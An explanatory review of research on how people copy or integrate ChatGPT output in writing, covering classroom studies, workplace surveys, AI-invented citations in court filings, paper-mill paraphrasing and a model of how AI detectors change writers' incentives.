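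Thomas and Huntley scored only the unaided first drafts, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combined length, variety of words, relevance and accuracy. They left out the fifth task because its topic seemed harder. Between the first and fourth tasks, the average rose from 2.77 to 2.97 among students who edited alone and from 2.82 to 2.97 among those who edited with ChatGPT. Both groups' unaided writing improved by about the same amount. Thomas and Huntley say that ChatGPT produced better final drafts, which is plausible, but they did not score those drafts.

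Accuracy improved more in the ChatGPT group, and relevance improved more in the other group. It is hard to attribute either difference to ChatGPT, because the groups were existing classes and the ChatGPT group had always spent 45 minutes reading in English before writing. The students also revised outside class, where nobody could see whether they considered the feedback or pasted in a corrected version. Some students in the ChatGPT group submitted plagiarized first drafts, which the researchers removed. The results suggest that a semester of revising with ChatGPT is no substitute for practice, but they don't show whether students who studied its corrections did better than students who copied them.

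### Remembering one's own essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember what they have just submitted. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Many in the ChatGPT group mostly pasted its text. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from what they had submitted, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also tended to feel less ownership of their essays.

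One would expect people who had not written the sentences to recall them poorly. Their weak recall shows that they paid little attention to the wording, but a person can forget the wording of an essay and still understand its subject.

The study became famous for the broader claim that relying on ChatGPT builds up a "cognitive debt". The claim rests largely on weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, and on a final session, with only 18 participants, in which people swapped conditions. Critics have objected to the small sample and to how the researchers analysed and reported the brain recordings. Lower activity during a task may only mean that the task was easier, so the recordings are poor evidence of a lasting decline in people's ability to think.

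### Richer conversations, similar essays

*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) found that university students learned no better with ChatGPT than with Google. One might expect ChatGPT to have an advantage if people learn more when they put more of their own thinking into a conversation, since most people type only a few words into a search engine. The researchers asked 20 students to learn how the internet works and how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The students wrote an essay on each topic, studied it for up to ten minutes, and then wrote about it again.

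The students' messages to ChatGPT were richer than their searches and more often described what they did not know. But two outside experts gave the later essays similar grades whichever tool the students had used. Divekar and colleagues suggest that students put their effort into finding and combining sources when they used Google, and into working out what to ask when they used ChatGPT.

This does not contradict the Othello results. Li and colleagues compared people who all had the same chatbot, and found that writing more did not fully explain the link with thinking aloud. Divekar and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google, and a Google user can think hard about a topic without typing those thoughts. A long, precise message to ChatGPT can also be a detailed request for a finished explanation. With only 20 students, the study could have missed a modest difference between the tools. The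 students could also consult their notes while writing, so some of the later essays may have contained ideas they had copied down but not yet understood.

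## Evidence from classrooms, workplaces and published errors

Field evidence comes from ordinary coursework, office work and court filings, where a bad result can lose someone a grade or a client. It can also cover months of use instead of an hour. But it usually lacks a comparison group, so nobody knows how the work would have turned out if the writer had used the chatbot differently. It also seldom records how the writer produced the text.

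### Students who could copy openly

In *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) studied six introductory writing classes at Boston University whose students received a paid ChatGPT subscription and lessons on using it critically. Instructors removed one of the usual reasons for hiding AI text by letting students submit major assignments in which ChatGPT had written up to 50% of the text, as long as its words were in blue. After the semester, 50 of the 89 students let the researchers analyse a paper, and 34 supplied chat logs, which contained 290 requests.

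Blue text made up 8.2% of the words in the papers, or about 205 words in a paper of 2,500. About half of the students used none. In the papers that had some, blue text averaged 13.2%. Half of the blue text discussed, analysed or combined ideas, and about a third summarized a source. Only about 7% of the blue text was in whole paragraphs.

These figures leave out much of ChatGPT's influence. Students did not have to mark their own sentences that ChatGPT had revised, and revision was their most common request. The marking also relied on students' honesty, although the instructors discussed drafts with them and saw no reason to suspect much underreporting.

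Madsen Hardy and colleagues found few whole paragraphs of AI text, and infer that students selected AI text and integrated it into their own writing. The students probably did select it, but a student can insert a single sentence without checking it as easily as a whole paragraph.

They did not assess the quality of the papers, so nobody knows whether students who kept AI text out wrote better ones. The students also knew when they signed up that the classes would encourage experiments with AI, and they may have been unusually thoughtful about it.

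Madsen Hardy and colleagues cite two earlier studies that address quality more directly. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that students who modified AI text produced better work than those who used it unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) watched doctoral students write for 30 minutes and found that weaker performers tended to take information from the AI without revising deeply. Both results fit the idea that integration helps, but good writers may revise more whether or not they use AI.

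### English learners with 45 minutes

In *Perceptions vs. practices*, Alsadoon (2026) recorded more of the process in a controlled session. Sixty women studying English at a university in Riyadh had 45 minutes to write an argumentative essay of 300 to 350 words and could use ChatGPT. Screen recordings captured all 512 of their requests. Alsadoon calculated a copy ratio, the share of each essay that matched text from ChatGPT.

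| | Boston | Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for new text | 18.6% | 16% |
| Requests for editing or revision | 24.5% | 22% |
| Requests for paraphrasing | Included in revision | 12% |
| Requests for ideas, plans or outlines | 13.1% | 32% |
| ChatGPT's share of the finished text | 8.2%, marked by students | 36%, by text matching |
| Researchers graded the work | No | No |

Students in Riyadh and Boston asked ChatGPT for new text about equally often, but the share of ChatGPT text in the Riyadh students' work was more than four times as high. Part of the gap probably comes from how the text was measured. Text matching, used in Riyadh, counts a student's own paragraph as copied if ChatGPT has corrected it, whereas the Boston students could leave such a paragraph unmarked.

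Time pressure may explain some of the rest. One student in Riyadh said, "When time ran out, I copied a full paragraph." Writing in a foreign language is a less convincing explanation by itself, because the 13 students in Boston who had learned English as a foreign language submitted less blue text than the others (5.2% of their words, compared with 9.8%).

Copying also varied widely among the Riyadh students, whom Alsadoon sorted into three groups. The largest group (42%) used ChatGPT mainly for ideas and editing and had an average copy ratio of about 0.22. Another 38% copied a moderate amount (0.39), and 20% relied on it heavily for drafting and translation (0.64). The study reports no measure of essay quality, so Alsadoon's labels for the first and last groups, "constructive" and "substitutive", are not evidence that the first group wrote better essays.

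Students who copied more also scored lower on a questionnaire about academic integrity (a correlation of −0.46). It is unclear what this score means, because Alsadoon treats a high score as a sign of both stronger integrity and acceptance of ChatGPT, and because teachers, who were stricter about using ChatGPT, scored lower than students.

### Confidence and checking at work

Surveys can cover a much wider range of tasks. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe three times they had done so. The 936 usable examples included a nurse's pamphlet for diabetic patients and a programmer's code for a web application. For each example, people reported whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own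 ability to do it and in their ability to evaluate the output.

People reported critical thinking in about 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting it (coefficient −0.69; e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50), equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds.

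Much of what people described as critical thinking was integration. Of the 319 people, 114 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources such as official guidelines or websites, 45 mentioned changing its style, and 36 mentioned keeping only the relevant parts. Among the obstacles, 44 people mentioned a lack of time and 58 mentioned difficulty inspecting the answers, for example because they did not know the subject well enough. Another 11 thought checking was not their job. One of them, who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns, left verification and rewriting to another part of the team.

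Checking less is sensible when the AI usually does a task well, so the link between confidence and checking does not show that people were careless. Lee and colleagues did not grade the work, so they could not tell whether people's confidence was justified, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation.

Self-reporting also makes the results less reliable. Some participants seem to have confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically, particularly when they were satisfied with the output. The researchers had also given them examples of critical thinking, which helped them recognize it but may have prompted them to report it more often.

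### Polished work that someone else has to fix

People who receive AI-made work may judge it differently from those who send it. In 2025, BetterUp, an online coaching platform (Fortune, 2025), and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. The researchers coined the word *workslop* for AI-made work that looks good but does little to advance the task.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, an estimated 15.4% of the work people received was workslop, and 53% of employees admitted sending it at least sometimes.

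BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people (10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12). Respondents said they spent nearly two hours on each incident, but AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, only about a sixth of it is an extra cost of AI. The estimate also does not appear to subtract any time senders saved. BetterUp may profit if employers see workslop as a problem that coaching can solve.

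The definition of workslop includes only bad work, so the survey cannot measure how often AI-assisted work is bad. Respondents may also have had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. They could have mistaken a good pasted report for the colleague's own writing, or blamed AI for a dull report that a person wrote. They probably also missed some errors, since graders in the consulting experiment found wrong memos more coherent when consultants had used GPT-4. The published results do not separate senders who pasted AI output from those who edited it.

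### Invented citations in court filings

Courts sometimes investigate how an error arose, so legal cases can reveal more about the writing process than most field records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

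Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most cases involve people who represented themselves.

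The quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, 232 more than Bloomberg Government reported at the end of 2025. If both counts cover the same kind of case, Charlotin found those 232 later, and he may also find more from recent quarters.

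Langham (2026) reports that lawyers in a federal case in Maryland disclosed that they had submitted a memorandum prepared exclusively with AI tools and had not independently verified it. In a Colorado case against United Airlines, according to Charlotin's database, the court found that a plaintiff without a lawyer had copied significant portions of her filings from an AI program. Her filings cited cases that did not exist.

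A document can go unchecked even when several people are responsible for it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had broken a federal rule by signing filings that contained invented or misrepresented legal authority. AI had produced the faulty citations, and nobody had checked them before filing.

#### A correction that kept the errors

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer edited AI text but left its errors in place. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief, and had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations. In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of the law.

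The lawyer's side filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge, Lori Will, raised the matter with the lawyers in July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026). The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI.

People's explanations for their errors can also be misleading. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Researchers who relied on his first explanation would have missed the AI use.

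### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases prove that copying can fail badly, but not how often it fails. If a lawyer pastes an accurate paragraph from a chatbot and the court accepts it, nobody writes a decision about it. Charlotin notes that his database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It leaves out copying that worked and errors that nobody noticed.

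Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many filings contain copied AI text. Suppose courts had caught 2,000 faulty filings. Those known failures would be 10% of the total if people had copied AI text into 20,000 filings, but 0.1% if they had copied it into two million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered."

Researchers have only a rough idea of how many court filings contain AI text. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

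To get a more reliable estimate, the Stanford researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as examples of AI text and estimated how many complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. This method may miss AI text that a lawyer has edited thoroughly. Even an exact count of AI-assisted complaints would be the wrong denominator for a failure rate of copying, because it would include people who checked and rewrote the chatbot's output.

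The cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to detect. An opponent can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but a weak argument is harder to prove wrong, and a court won't learn that an editor deleted a sound argument from a chatbot's draft. The cases would therefore make copying look worse than integration even if the two produced equally good filings.

### Rewording to avoid detection

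Published research contains traces of copying too. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) cites papers that contain phrases such as "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, although their authors had not disclosed using a language model. A leftover phrase is strong evidence that someone pasted text without proofreading it properly. It does not prove that the findings are wrong, and authors who delete the phrase leave no such trace.

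Other authors alter copied text so that nobody will recognize it. Besançon describes companies known as *paper mills*, which produce fake research papers by copying existing ones and running them through paraphrasing tools to evade plagiarism checks. The tools replace technical terms with nonsense:

| Original term | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| Immune system | Invulnerable framework |
| Signal to noise | Flag to clamor |
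| Artificial intelligence | Computerized reasoning |
| Random forest (a statistical method) | Arbitrary backwoods |

An automated scan found such "tortured phrases" in 6,583 papers published by IEEE, an engineering association. The source text came from existing papers rather than a chatbot, so the count is weak evidence of how common chatbot copying is. However, people can disguise a chatbot's text in the same way.

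A measure of similarity in wording could wrongly count this disguise as integration. Like Ben's changes to the library memo, the rewording corrects no false claims, so the new text is at best as accurate as the original, and less accurate if a new word changes the meaning of a technical term. Rewording can still make a text clearer, but a writer trying to avoid detection may choose a word because it is unusual rather than because it is right.

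#### How a detector can lower quality

AI detectors give people a reason to reword text even when they would otherwise have left it alone. In July 2026, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, analysed this incentive with a mathematical model. A writer chooses what fraction of the work to give to an AI, and then how much to alter the result. The detector flags a text when one attribute, such as the number of AI-sounding phrases, exceeds a threshold. The writer tries to maximize:

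quality − penalty if flagged − cost of one's own writing − cost of altering the text

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that quality falls for some writers even when the detector penalizes something that makes writing worse, such as clichés.

In an invented example, an AI's essay earns 8 points for its arguments and loses 1 for its five clichés, so its quality is 7. The student's own essay would earn 4 points and contain no clichés. The detector flags any essay with more than two clichés, the penalty is severe, and removing clichés afterwards would take too much effort. The student therefore gives the AI only 40% of the work, which puts the essay 40% of the way from the student's own to the AI's:

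| | All AI | 40% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points for arguments | 8 | 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6 |
| Clichés | 5 | 2 |
| Points lost for clichés | 1 | 0.4 |
| Quality | 7 | 5.2 |

The essay has fewer clichés, but the student lost more from the weaker arguments than they gained from the better style. If a detector instead flags polished writing, it harms the work more directly, because people may add typos to seem human.

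A detector can also increase the use of AI. Some people write their own text partly to avoid an AI's clichés. If the detector sometimes flags their writing too, they have to remove suspicious phrases whether or not they use AI, so they may decide to use it for its arguments.

The results show that such writers can exist in the model, but they do not measure how common these writers are in classrooms. For other writers, the same kind of detector raises quality or makes no difference. The model also assumes that people know the detector's exact threshold, which they rarely do with commercial detectors.

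As a partial test, Jagadeesan and colleagues analysed the words in computer science abstracts. More style words rose and then fell in frequency between 2022 and 2025 than in any of eight earlier three-year periods. Authors may have started removing words that readers associate with AI, but newer models may also use those words less.

Whether editing to avoid detection makes a text more accurate depends on what the detector looks for. Deleting the word "delve" to avoid a flag doesn't correct any errors, but replacing an invented reference with a real one does, even if the motive is the same.
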